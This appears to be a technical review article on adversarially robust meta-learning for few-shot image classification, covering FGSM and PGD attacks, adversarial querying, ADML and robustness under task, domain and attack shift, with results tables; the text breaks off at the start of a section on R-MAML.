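# Adversarial meta-learning for few-shot classification and its robustness on unseen domains

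## Few-shot learning, adversarial attacks and three kinds of shift

Few-shot classification means sorting images into classes with only a few labelled examples of each class, often five and sometimes one. A standard image classifier trains on hundreds or thousands of examples per class, and retraining it on five would mostly teach it the quirks of those five images. Meta-learning avoids this by training the network on many thousands of small classification problems instead of one large one. Each problem has its own classes and its own few examples, and training continues until the network can quickly learn an unfamiliar problem of the same kind.

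Adversarial meta-learning adds an attack to that training. Small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture's pixels can make an image classifier misread it, even though a person would see no difference. During meta-training, an algorithm keeps producing such altered pictures, and the network has to classify them correctly as well. Researchers have been trying since 2018 to build networks that resist attack even on classes they have only just learned from five pictures each, but the resistance is often much weaker on new material than on the training material.

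### One task, from support set to score

The basic unit of a few-shot experiment is the task, which many papers call an episode. To build one from photographs, a researcher might draw five classes at random, such as guitar, lion, malamute, hourglass and trifle, and then five labelled images of each. These 25 images form the support set, the only data the model has for learning the task. Other images of the same five classes form the query set. *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019) uses 15 query images per class at test time, or 75 in total. The model adapts to the support set and then assigns each query image to one of the five classes. Its score is the share it classifies correctly.

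This is a 5-way 5-shot task. An N-way K-shot task has N classes with K labelled images of each. Random guessing gets one query image in N right on average, so chance accuracy in any 5-way task is 20%, regardless of K. Robust few-shot scores are low by the standards of ordinary image classification, and some are very close to chance.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

Meta-training wraps one learning process inside another. Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, set out the common scheme. Write θ for the weights that all tasks share, and S and Q for the support and query sets of a task. In the inner loop the model adapts: a fitting procedure A takes the shared weights and the support set and returns a model for this task alone. In the outer loop the adapted model classifies the query images, and the training algorithm moves the shared weights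 in whatever direction would have given a lower query loss after adaptation:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\, L\big(F_{A(\theta,S_i)},\, Q_i\big)$$

Here n is the number of tasks in the batch, γ is a step size, L is the loss and F is the network with its adapted weights. The gradient is with respect to θ, the weights before adaptation, so it has to pass backwards through the procedure A. A therefore has to be differentiable. It also has to be fast, because it runs on every training task.

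During meta-training, the outer loop uses the query labels to compute the loss that updates the shared weights. At test time the outer loop does not run. The model adapts to the support set of a new task, and the query labels are used only to score its predictions.

### Four ways to adapt

Most of the robust methods start from one of four learners, which differ in the choice of A.

The most general is MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed. It adapts by ordinary gradient descent on every weight in the network. With a single step of size η, the adapted weights are

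$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(F_\theta, S)$$

and the outer loop searches for a starting point θ from which one such step, or a few, lowers the query loss a great deal. The outer gradient is then a gradient of a gradient, which costs an extra backward pass through the network. Finn and colleagues also tried a first-order approximation that drops it.

The other three learners adapt only a small part of the network to each task. An encoder turns each image into a feature vector, and a small classifier, called the head, is fitted to those features anew for each task. Only the outer loop updates the encoder.

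ProtoNet has the simplest head. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) average the feature vectors of a class's support images to get that class's prototype. The head then assigns each query image to the class with the nearest prototype, by squared Euclidean distance, so it needs no optimisation at this stage. In a 1-shot task, the prototype is just the features of the single support image, so an unusual image can put the prototype in the wrong place. Snell and colleagues also show that this rule is equivalent to a linear classifier in which a class with prototype c has weights 2c and a constant term of −c·c.

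R2-D2 fits its linear classifier by ridge regression, meaning least squares with a penalty on large weights. Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers*, stack the support features into a matrix X with one row per image, code the labels as a matrix Y of zeros and ones, and look for the weights W that minimise ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖². The answer has a closed form:

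$$W = X^{\top}(XX^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}Y$$

The matrix in brackets has one row and one column per support image, so it is 25 by 25 in a 5-way 5-shot task. Its size does not depend on the length of the feature vectors, which hold 72,576 numbers each in Bertinetto and colleagues' network for the mini-ImageNet photographs. Inverting a matrix this small takes almost no time, and standard software can differentiate the whole formula.

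MetaOptNet, from Lee and colleagues, uses a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to separate the support images of different classes by a wide margin, with a penalty for each image that falls short. The problem has no closed-form solution, but it is convex and has a single optimum that a solver can find. Lee and colleagues differentiate the conditions that hold at this optimum, so they don't need to store the solver's steps. Their formulation has one unknown for each pair of support image and class, which makes 125 for the task above.

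### Adversarial examples, FGSM and PGD

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed within a set limit so that a model misclassifies it. The limit, ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Few-shot researchers usually set ε to 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that such small shifts do so much harm because their effects add up across inputs. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, pushing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by ε times m times n. The change in output therefore grows with n even when ε stays fixed. A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels has 21,168 input values, so many imperceptible changes can add up to a large one. Deep networks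 are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

The argument leads straight to an attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. It assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. The attacker asks, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and then moves all of them at once by the full allowance:

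$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

With ε at a quarter of the pixel range, this single step made one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassify 89.4% of a test set of handwritten digits. But Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that FGSM is designed for speed, and that several smaller steps under the same limit work better.

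Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes those smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. The attacker starts from a random point within the limit and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the size of one step and Π is the projection, which returns any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the edge of the permitted range. Goldblum and colleagues test with 20 steps of 2/255 under a limit of 8/255. A pixel value of 100 can then end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Four steps in one direction are enough to get from the original value to the edge, and the remaining steps let the attacker change course as the gradient changes. In a few-shot test the target is the adapted model: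 it first learns the task from clean support images, and the attacker then perturbs the query images.

Natural accuracy is accuracy on the unperturbed query images, and robust accuracy is accuracy on the perturbed ones. Goldblum and colleagues measured both for the four learners after ordinary meta-training, with no defence, on 5-shot tasks from mini-ImageNet.

| Learner | What it fits for a new task | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD, ε = 8/255) |
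|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | All weights, by gradient steps | 60.25% | 0.03% |
| ProtoNet | Class averages of features | 70.23% | 0.00% |
| R2-D2 | Linear head, by ridge regression | 73.02% | 0.00% |
| MetaOptNet | Linear head, by support vector machine | 78.12% | 0.00% |

The wide margin of the support vector machine gave no protection at all. (MetaOptNet's lead in natural accuracy has little to do with its head, either. On R2-D2's encoder it scored 73.15%, practically the same as R2-D2 itself.)

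These figures also show that robust accuracy can fall below chance. A white-box attacker can make a model misclassify nearly every image, whereas a classifier that always predicts the same class would keep 20% accuracy on 5-way tasks under any attack. A robust accuracy of around 20% on these tasks is therefore very weak evidence that a network has learned anything robust.

Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it, and a stronger attack can only lower the figure. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD is close to the best gradient-based attack. They attacked individual images from 100,000 random starting points each, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. But they tested ordinary classifiers on two small-image datasets, and a single start is not always enough in few-shot work. When Goldblum and colleagues used PGD with 20 random restarts to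 attack an R2-D2 head on an encoder trained with ordinary adversarial training, robust accuracy fell from 25.33% to 19.75%, from a little above chance to just below it.

### The adversarial training objective

The obvious defence is to train on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed FGSM examples into training, generating new ones against the current state of the network as they went, and the error on FGSM examples in the digit test fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues put the idea in the form that nearly everyone has used since:

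$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the maximization by finding the perturbation δ that most increases the loss on the image without changing any pixel value by more than ε. The trainer solves the minimization by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, one runs PGD on each training batch, replaces the original images with the perturbed ones and takes a normal training step. If the loss were low for every permitted δ, no attack within the limit could succeed, but training can't guarantee this because PGD only approximates the maximum.

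Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training, because each training step contains several attack steps, and it is only partly effective. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' network had thousands of training images per class. It reached 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks, and 64% against attackers who had no access to the network and had to craft their images using another one. They also found that resisting strong attacks takes a considerably larger network than classifying clean images does, which is a problem for few-shot learning, where four-layer encoders are common.

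Unlike ordinary classification, few-shot learning requires a trainer applying the objective to choose which set of images to attack, because each task has support images and query images. The trainer can perturb either set or both. This attack is the "inner maximisation", which is separate from the "inner loop", the adaptation to a task. Adversarial querying, Goldblum and colleagues' method, perturbs only the query images.

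### Omniglot, mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS

Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 examples of each character, each drawn by a different person. Researchers usually shrink the images to 28 by 28 pixels and treat rotated copies as additional classes. The dataset is easy to classify and easy to defend. A naturally trained MAML model had an accuracy of 0.03% under PGD on mini-ImageNet, but 82.28% under PGD on 5-shot Omniglot in Goldblum and colleagues' tests. High robust accuracy on Omniglot is therefore weak evidence that a defence is effective.

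Mini-ImageNet is harder. It has 100 classes from the much larger ImageNet collection, each with 600 colour photographs at 84 by 84 pixels. The standard split uses 64 classes for meta-training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. Bertinetto and colleagues made CIFAR-FS as a lighter alternative, using the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Dong, Wang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarially Robust Few-shot Image Classification with Generalizable Representations*, use the same 64/16/20 split for both.

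### Task shift, domain shift and attack shift

A robust few-shot learner can meet something new at test time in three different respects, and papers do not always keep them apart.

Under task shift, the classes are new but the dataset is the same. A network meta-trained on the 64 training classes of mini-ImageNet faces task shift when it has to distinguish between five of the 20 test classes.

Domain shift means that the test tasks come from a different dataset or use a different kind of image. For example, Dong and colleagues trained on CIFAR-FS and tested on mini-ImageNet, which has different classes and a different image size. The adversarially queried learner had 18.81% robust accuracy on 5-shot tasks, slightly worse than chance.

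In attack shift, the attack at test time is stronger than the one used in training or works differently. Dong and colleagues limited perturbations to 8/255 in training and varied the limit at test time. On 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, the adversarially queried learner kept 30.80% robust accuracy at 8/255 but only 8.13% at 16/255. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so raising the limit cannot improve any model's robust accuracy. It is therefore more informative to compare different models at the same larger limit.

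These shifts often occur together. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, trained robust versions of MAML at ε = 2/255 and tested them on 2,400 unseen 5-way 1-shot tasks at ε up to 10/255, which combines attack shift with task shift. Domain shift nearly always involves new classes too. To find out which shift caused a loss of robustness, one has to hold the others constant, using at least the same attack, ε and number of shots on both sides of the comparison.

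Natural accuracy usually changes with the dataset too, and a model that can no longer recognise clean images will not recognise perturbed ones. Dividing robust accuracy by natural accuracy helps to separate the accuracy lost to the new dataset from the accuracy lost to the attack. In the test at 8/255 above, the adversarially queried learner had a natural accuracy of 64.47% and a robust-to-natural ratio of 0.48, so it kept just under half of its accuracy under attack. The ratio should be reported with both accuracies, because a classifier that always predicts the same class has a perfect ratio of 1.

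The standard few-shot benchmark varies only the classes. As Bertinetto and colleagues state the rule, no class or image may appear in both meta-training and meta-testing. But both sets of classes come from the same dataset, so the photographs share the same origin, resolution and processing, and a random split can put related classes on both sides. Bertinetto and colleagues report natural accuracies to within 0.2 percentage points after averaging over 10,000 tasks, yet on mini-ImageNet every task uses five of the same 20 classes, which allow only 15,504 choices. That narrow margin measures the variation from sampling tasks within those classes, not the uncertainty about images from elsewhere. Researchers such as Lee and colleagues also select their final network within the dataset, by its score on the validation classes. A high benchmark score, natural or robust, is therefore evidence about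 task shift but not direct evidence about domain shift.

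## Adversarial querying and the first robust meta-learners

*Adversarial Meta-Learning* (Yin, Tang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the earliest robust meta-learner, a variant of MAML called ADML (adversarial meta-learner). ADML attacked both the support images and the query images of a few-shot task. Its threat model was wider than that of most later work, since an attacker might alter a new task's query images, its support images, or both.

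### ADML and its crossed updates

For every training task, ADML makes an attacked copy of each support image and each query image. Any attack would do, but Yin and colleagues used FGSM. ADML then adapts twice from the same shared weights θ, once on the attacked support images and once on the clean ones:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{adv}} = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta L(F_\theta, S_{\mathrm{adv}}), \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{clean}} = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta L(F_\theta, S)$$

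The outer loop crosses the pairs. It scores the weights that adapted to attacked support images on clean queries, and the weights that adapted to clean support images on attacked queries. Each score gives one update of the shared weights, summed over the tasks in the batch:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\nabla_\theta \sum_i L(F_{\theta_{\mathrm{adv},i}}, Q_i), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\nabla_\theta \sum_i L(F_{\theta_{\mathrm{clean},i}}, Q_{\mathrm{adv},i})$$

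Yin and colleagues compare this to arm-wrestling. Each adaptation pulls the weights towards one kind of image, and the outer loop penalises them for failing on the other kind. Only a starting point that suits both kinds does well on both losses. To test whether the crossing mattered, they also trained MAML-AD, a simpler method that runs ordinary MAML with clean and attacked images mixed in both sets.

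All three methods used a four-layer encoder. The table gives their accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, with FGSM at ε = 2 in both training and testing.

| Method | Clean support, clean queries | Clean support, attacked queries | Attacked support, clean queries | Attacked support, attacked queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 61.45% | 36.65% | 41.49% | 45.46% |
| MAML-AD | 57.13% | 41.65% | 43.21% | 52.07% |
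| ADML | 59.38% | 57.03% | 58.06% | 55.27% |

With clean support images, an attack on the queries lowered accuracy by 24.80 points for MAML, 15.48 for MAML-AD and only 2.35 for ADML. ADML also lost very little accuracy on clean images. Its 1-shot results were similar but weaker, at 48.00% on clean queries and 43.00% on attacked ones. On 5-shot tasks from CIFAR-100, the attack lowered ADML's accuracy from 69.90% to 65.68%.

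Some of these figures suggest that ADML had learned to handle FGSM in particular. Ordinary MAML was meta-trained without attacks, yet after adapting to 25 attacked support images it classified attacked queries more accurately than clean ones. So the FGSM perturbations probably share a pattern that a network can learn from 25 examples. On CIFAR-100, ADML's accuracy under attack was 65.68% at ε = 2 but only 59.15% at ε = 0.2, so the smaller perturbation did more damage. An attacker allowed ε = 2 can also use the smaller perturbations, so ADML's true robust accuracy at ε = 2 was no higher than about 59%. FGSM missed the better attack because it always takes the full step, and ADML had trained on steps of that size.

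### The PGD retest

Goldblum and colleagues re-implemented ADML and attacked it with 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255. On 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, ADML's natural accuracy was 47.75%, but its robust accuracy was 18.49%, slightly worse than chance.

It is tempting to read the fall from 57.03% to 18.49% as the difference between FGSM and PGD, but ε changed too. Yin and colleagues do not state the pixel scale for their ε of 2. On a scale from 0 to 1 it would exceed the whole range, so they presumably meant 2 of 255 brightness levels, a quarter of the limit in the retest. (Anyone who starts from the 1-shot figure of 43.00% is also comparing different numbers of labelled images.)

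The trained network also differed. Its natural accuracy was 11.63 points lower than in the original paper, and the choice of test attack can't affect natural accuracy. Ordinary MAML scored about the same for both groups, at 61.45% and 60.25%, so the gap probably comes from how each group trained ADML. I think the retest is good evidence that ADML does not withstand what is now the standard attack, but it doesn't show how ADML's original network would have performed against PGD at ε = 2.

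### How adversarial querying trains

Goldblum and colleagues' own method, adversarial querying or AQ, appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2020. It keeps one half of ADML's crossed scheme, the half with clean support images and attacked queries. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(F_{A(\theta,S)},\, x+\delta,\, y\big)\Big]$$

where S is the support set of a task and (x, y) is a query image with its label. This is the adversarial training objective of Mądry and colleagues with A(θ, S), the weights after adaptation, in the place of θ. The shared weights themselves may be easy to attack, so long as the models that grow out of them are not.

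One round of training goes as follows.

1. Sample a batch of tasks, each with a support set and a query set.
2. Adapt to the clean support images of each task, which gives the task's own weights θᵢ = A(θ, Sᵢ).
3. Run PGD on the query images against the adapted model, raising its loss as far as ε allows.
4. Compute the adapted model's loss on the perturbed queries, pass the gradient back through A to the shared weights, average over the batch and update θ.

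The attack in step 3 targets a model that has already learned the task, as a test-time attack would. Yin and colleagues' algorithm does not specify whether FGSM attacks the model with the shared weights or the adapted ones.

When R2-D2 is the learner, step 2 fits a ridge regression to the 25 support images, and step 3 searches for changes to the query images that push their features across the resulting linear boundaries. Step 4 updates the encoder so that these changes do less harm. The head is fitted from scratch on clean images for every task, so any robustness AQ gives to new classes must be in the encoder.

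The procedure does not depend on the choice of A, and Goldblum and colleagues ran it with all four learners. At test time the model adapts to clean support images in the usual way, with no extra computation.

Goldblum and colleagues calculate that AQ training with n attack steps takes n + 1 times as many gradient steps as ordinary meta-learning. *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification* (Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2022), which copied AQ's attack settings, lists them as seven steps of 2/255 under a limit of 8/255, so the factor would be eight. The measured training times rose by less, presumably because the attack steps reuse the fitted head and do not repeat the adaptation. On four graphics cards, an epoch took 1.4 times as long as without the attack for ProtoNet, 2.7 times for R2-D2 and 4.7 times for MetaOptNet. At that rate, the 60 epochs of training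 take about 11 hours for R2-D2 and 93 for MetaOptNet.

### Accuracy on new classes

Undefended ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet also scored zero under PGD on CIFAR-FS and in 1-shot tasks, as they had on 5-shot mini-ImageNet. For models trained with AQ, Goldblum and colleagues measured the following natural and robust accuracies on 5-way tasks, again using 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Learner with AQ | mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot |
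|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 33.31% / 17.69% | 52.04% / 27.99% | 42.33% / 26.48% | 63.53% / 40.11% |
| R2-D2 | 37.91% / 20.59% | 57.87% / 31.52% | 52.38% / 32.33% | 69.25% / 44.80% |
| MetaOptNet | 43.74% / 18.37% | 60.71% / 28.08% | 53.27% / 30.74% | 71.07% / 43.79% |

The best 5-shot results are clearly above chance, by about 12 points on mini-ImageNet and 25 on CIFAR-FS. In the 1-shot setting on mini-ImageNet, all three learners ended up near 20%, which is better than zero but not clearly better than chance, and so of no use under attack.

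With AQ, R2-D2 lost 15.15 points of natural accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet and 13.56 on CIFAR-FS. Several NeurIPS reviewers objected to this, and one reviewer of the paper by Goldblum and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can also choose not to attack. That reviewer proposed averaging natural and robust accuracy, which gives 44.69% for R2-D2 with AQ on 5-shot mini-ImageNet and 36.51% without it. AQ leads by 8 points on this measure, compared with 31 on robust accuracy alone. The average equals overall accuracy only if half of all images come from an attacker. If attacks are much rarer, the undefended network is more accurate overall.

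Goldblum and colleagues tried to adjust the balance between natural and robust accuracy with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Its loss has one term for accuracy on the clean image and another for the difference between the predictions on the clean and the perturbed image. A coefficient, 1/λ, sets the weight of the second term, and a larger value should favour robustness. In the query step of R2-D2, a coefficient of 3 raised 5-shot robust accuracy on mini-ImageNet from 31.52% to 32.30% but cut natural accuracy from 57.87% to 51.51%. On CIFAR-FS it raised robust accuracy by 1.74 points and cut natural accuracy by 7.84 points. At a coefficient of 6, natural accuracy on mini-ImageNet fell to 34.29% and robust accuracy to 22.04%. A network can also make the second term small by giving nearly the same prediction for every image, which does not make it more accurate on perturbed images.

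### Attacks other than the standard one

A defence can look strong because it makes the gradients useless to the attacker, even though the model still makes errors that a different attack could find. Goldblum and colleagues checked for this with several other attacks on R2-D2. PGD with 20 random restarts lowered AQ's robust accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet only from 31.52% to 30.31%. Under MI-FGSM, an iterated version of FGSM with momentum, accuracy was 31.87%.

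They also crafted perturbations on a different network, an adversarially trained ResNet-12, and applied them to the AQ model on CIFAR-FS. This kind of attack does not need the target's gradients, so it should do better than a white-box attack if those gradients are misleading. It did worse, leaving AQ with 59.68% accuracy, compared with 44.80% under white-box PGD. The undefended R2-D2 fell to zero accuracy even on these transferred perturbations.

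DeepFool, which searches for a nearby decision boundary, reduced AQ's accuracy to 14.45% on mini-ImageNet. This figure is not comparable with the others because DeepFool's perturbations can exceed AQ's limit of 8/255.

On CIFAR-FS, AQ scored higher against PGD with 20 restarts (46.57%) than against PGD with a single start (44.80%). This should not happen, because an attacker who keeps the best of 20 attempts cannot do worse than with one. Goldblum and colleagues put the sampling error below 0.13 points, so something else must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the trained network. I would not draw strong conclusions from differences of one or two points between their tables, especially as they did no hyperparameter search.

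### Defending only at adaptation time

Meta-training under attack takes a lot of compute. A defence that would need much less is to meta-train the network normally and do adversarial training only on the support images of each new task. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with MAML, perturbing the support images with seven-step PGD during adaptation. They ran the same test on their other MAML variants, including one meta-trained with attacks on both support and query images. Each cell below gives natural and robust accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks.

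| Meta-training of MAML | Adapts to clean support images | Adapts to perturbed support images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.25% / 0.03% | 32.45% / 1.55% |
| ADML | 47.75% / 18.49% | 47.27% / 20.23% |
| AQ (queries attacked) | 33.45% / 23.07% | 33.03% / 23.29% |
| Queries and support attacked | 29.98% / 22.55% | 30.44% / 23.03% |

The defence barely helped the ordinary network. It raised robust accuracy to only 1.55% and reduced natural accuracy by almost half. A few gradient steps on twenty-five images are apparently not enough to make a fragile encoder robust. On Omniglot, the same defence raised robust accuracy from 82.28% to 87.94%, but the undefended network was already fairly robust there.

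Goldblum and colleagues claim that AQ achieves higher robust and natural accuracy than ADML. The table supports this for R2-D2 trained with AQ, but that comparison changes the learner as well as the training method. When both methods used MAML, AQ's robust accuracy was 4.58 points higher than ADML's, but its natural accuracy was 14.30 points lower. On 1-shot tasks, MAML trained with AQ barely worked, with 21.42% natural and 17.9% robust accuracy.

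### Attacking the support images as well

Goldblum and colleagues argue for leaving the support images clean because the loss on attacked queries, after adaptation to clean support images, is a direct proxy for robust accuracy at test time. If the trainer attacks only the support images, the loss instead measures accuracy on clean queries after adaptation to attacked images. One of ADML's two updates uses this combination. That may partly explain why ADML kept more natural accuracy than AQ but less robust accuracy, though no experiment isolated the effect of that update.

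Attacking both the support and query sets is the more plausible alternative to AQ, but it would double the number of attacks in training. In the 5-shot mini-ImageNet test, its robust accuracy was slightly lower than AQ's and its natural accuracy was 3.47 points lower. On 1-shot tasks, it was slightly better than AQ on both measures (22.39% and 19.07%), but the 1-shot results are too close to chance to favour either method.

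The result was much stranger on 5-shot Omniglot, where AQ had 95.85% robust accuracy. Attacking the support images during training as well lowered this to 77.73%, less than ordinary MAML had with no defence. Adapting to perturbed support images at test time brought it back to 95.65%. The network seems to have learned to become robust by adapting to attacked images, and so to have done badly when the support images were clean. There was hardly any such dependence on Mini-ImageNet, where robust accuracy was 22.55% after clean adaptation and 23.03% after adversarial adaptation.

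The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of the paper by Goldblum and colleagues called the result puzzling and asked for a convincing explanation. Wang and colleagues later offered an explanation in their work on R-MAML, where they asked at which stage of MAML the network becomes robust. Goldblum and colleagues ran their experiment only on MAML. They did not repeat it with R2-D2 or MetaOptNet, which gave AQ its best results, partly because attacking the support images would make those learners' fast solvers require more computation on new tasks.

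### Adapting only the last layer

MAML adapts every weight, which might undo some of the robustness gained in meta-training. Earlier work on adversarially robust transfer learning found that retraining the early layers of a robust network damages its robustness, while retraining only the late layers largely preserves it. Goldblum and colleagues therefore used adversarial querying to train a version of MAML that adapts only the final layer, both in meta-training and at test time.

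Natural accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet rose from 33.45% to 40.06%, and robust accuracy from 23.07% to 25.15%, so there is little reason to adapt the whole network here. But the ratio of robust to natural accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.63. The new model classified more clean images correctly, and some of those additional images were still classified correctly under attack. This doesn't show that a robust encoder was protected from damage, so the experiment gives only modest support to the idea that adaptation was destroying robustness.

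### The choice of head

R2-D2 had the highest robust accuracy in all four columns of the AQ results, even though MetaOptNet has a more powerful encoder. To separate the effect of the head from that of the encoder, Goldblum and colleagues trained the other heads on R2-D2's encoder, again with AQ. On 5-shot mini-ImageNet, R2-D2's ridge regression reached 31.52% robust accuracy, ProtoNet's class averages 28.39% and MetaOptNet's support vector machine 24.68%. On CIFAR-FS, the figures were 44.80%, 40.59% and 41.90%.

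Ridge regression came first on both datasets, while the other two heads swapped places. In ordinary meta-training, the same change of head made almost no difference to natural accuracy, so the attack reveals a difference between the heads that clean images do not. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that ridge regression may simply be the better way to fit a robust classifier. The advantage could also come from the encoder, because in step 4 of AQ the gradient passes through the head on its way to the shared weights. The three encoders therefore had the same architecture but different weights. Separating the two effects would require fitting all three heads to a single trained encoder.

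### Robust transfer learning as a rival

None of these experiments tests whether meta-learning justifies its added complexity. Robust transfer learning is the simpler alternative. It applies ordinary adversarial training to all the source classes at once, keeps the encoder and fits a new head for each task. Goldblum and colleagues tested it with the same encoder architectures and heads as AQ, using seven-step PGD in training. The table shows natural and robust accuracy on 5-shot tasks, with the robust-to-natural ratio in brackets.

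| Learner | mini-ImageNet, transfer | mini-ImageNet, AQ | CIFAR-FS, transfer | CIFAR-FS, AQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 32.79% / 18.03% (0.55) | 33.45% / 23.07% (0.69) | not reported | not reported |
| ProtoNet | 31.14% / 22.31% (0.72) | 52.04% / 27.99% (0.54) | 45.98% / 35.63% (0.77) | 63.53% / 40.11% (0.63) |
| R2-D2 | 39.13% / 25.33% (0.65) | 57.87% / 31.52% (0.54) | 53.26% / 33.33% (0.63) | 69.25% / 44.80% (0.65) |
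| MetaOptNet | 50.23% / 22.45% (0.45) | 60.71% / 28.08% (0.46) | 60.72% / 35.11% (0.58) | 71.07% / 43.79% (0.62) |

AQ had higher robust accuracy than robust transfer learning in every row, by between 4 and 12 points, and higher natural accuracy too, usually by a much wider margin. With the R2-D2 head on mini-ImageNet, AQ led by 18.74 points in natural accuracy and 6.19 in robust accuracy, but robust transfer learning kept a larger share of its accuracy under attack. That advantage disappeared under PGD with 20 restarts, which lowered the transferred model to 19.75% and AQ to 30.31%, about half of each model's natural accuracy. On this evidence, AQ's encoder was better mainly at distinguishing new classes, and only slightly better, if at all, at keeping correct answers correct under attack.

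That makes the transfer baseline's natural accuracy important, and at 39.13% it is strikingly low. One NeurIPS reviewer found this surprising because ordinary transfer learning is a very good baseline for few-shot classification without attacks. A poor fit between encoder and head may partly explain it. AQ trains the encoder through the head it will later use, whereas the transferred encoder is first combined with ridge regression or class averages on the test tasks. A transfer method with a better-suited head could close much of the gap, and Subramanya and Pirsiavash later reported one that matched or beat AQ.

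The other low-compute alternatives did worse. Goldblum and colleagues added denoising blocks, which filter noise out of the feature maps, to R2-D2 with AQ and saw no improvement (57.68% natural and 31.14% robust accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet). They also tried cleaning up attacked images before an ordinary R2-D2 network classified them. DefenseGAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce, reached 35.15% natural and 28.05% robust accuracy on 5-shot CIFAR-FS. Another defence, which removes noise and then sharpens the image with a super-resolution network, had the same natural accuracy and 23.00% robust accuracy. Both were far below AQ's 69.25% and 44.80%, even though Goldblum and colleagues had trained the generator and the super-resolution network on all 100 CIFAR-100 classes, including the test classes.

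### New classes, but the same dataset and the same attacker

AQ's tests show that robustness can carry over to classes the network never saw in training, at least with five labelled images per class, and even against an attacker with full access to the adapted model. This was an advance in 2020, because the only earlier robust meta-learner had failed the same test and ordinary meta-learners scored zero.

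However, the test classes came from the same collections as the training classes. A reviewer complained that the datasets were small and did not test generalisation outside the training distribution, and asked for results on Meta-Dataset, a larger and more varied benchmark. According to the meta-review, Goldblum and colleagues ran such tests in response, but the published paper reports no results for a network trained on one dataset and tested on another. Its mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS figures come from separate networks, each trained and tested on a single dataset, so the good CIFAR-FS score does not show how the mini-ImageNet network would perform on CIFAR-FS.

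The attack hardly changed between training and testing either. Apart from DeepFool, the white-box tests added steps, restarts or momentum but used the same per-pixel limit of ε = 8/255. A network can pass all these tests and still fail at a larger ε.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested AQ only with support images that no attacker had altered. Tampering matters more in few-shot learning than elsewhere because each labelled image has so much influence on the classifier. According to *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025), an attack called ASP uses PGD to find small changes to the support images that raise the adapted model's loss on the queries, and it can cut accuracy sharply even when the attacker controls only a small fraction of the support set. Yin and colleagues had included attacked support images in their tests of ADML, but only with FGSM. Goldblum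 and colleagues perturbed support images only as a defence, to make the adapted model more robust.

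## R-MAML and the stage at which robustness is learned

Adversarial querying attacks only the query images, a choice Goldblum and colleagues defended partly because it saves computation. Wang and colleagues asked whether a MAML network becomes robust in the inner loop, as the network adapts to a task, or in the outer loop, as training updates the shared weights. They presented their answer at ICLR 2021, together with a family of methods called R-MAML.

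### One objective with two weights

All the R-MAML methods come from a single objective. Each loop has its ordinary loss on clean images plus a robust loss on attacked ones, and a weight sets how much the robust loss counts:

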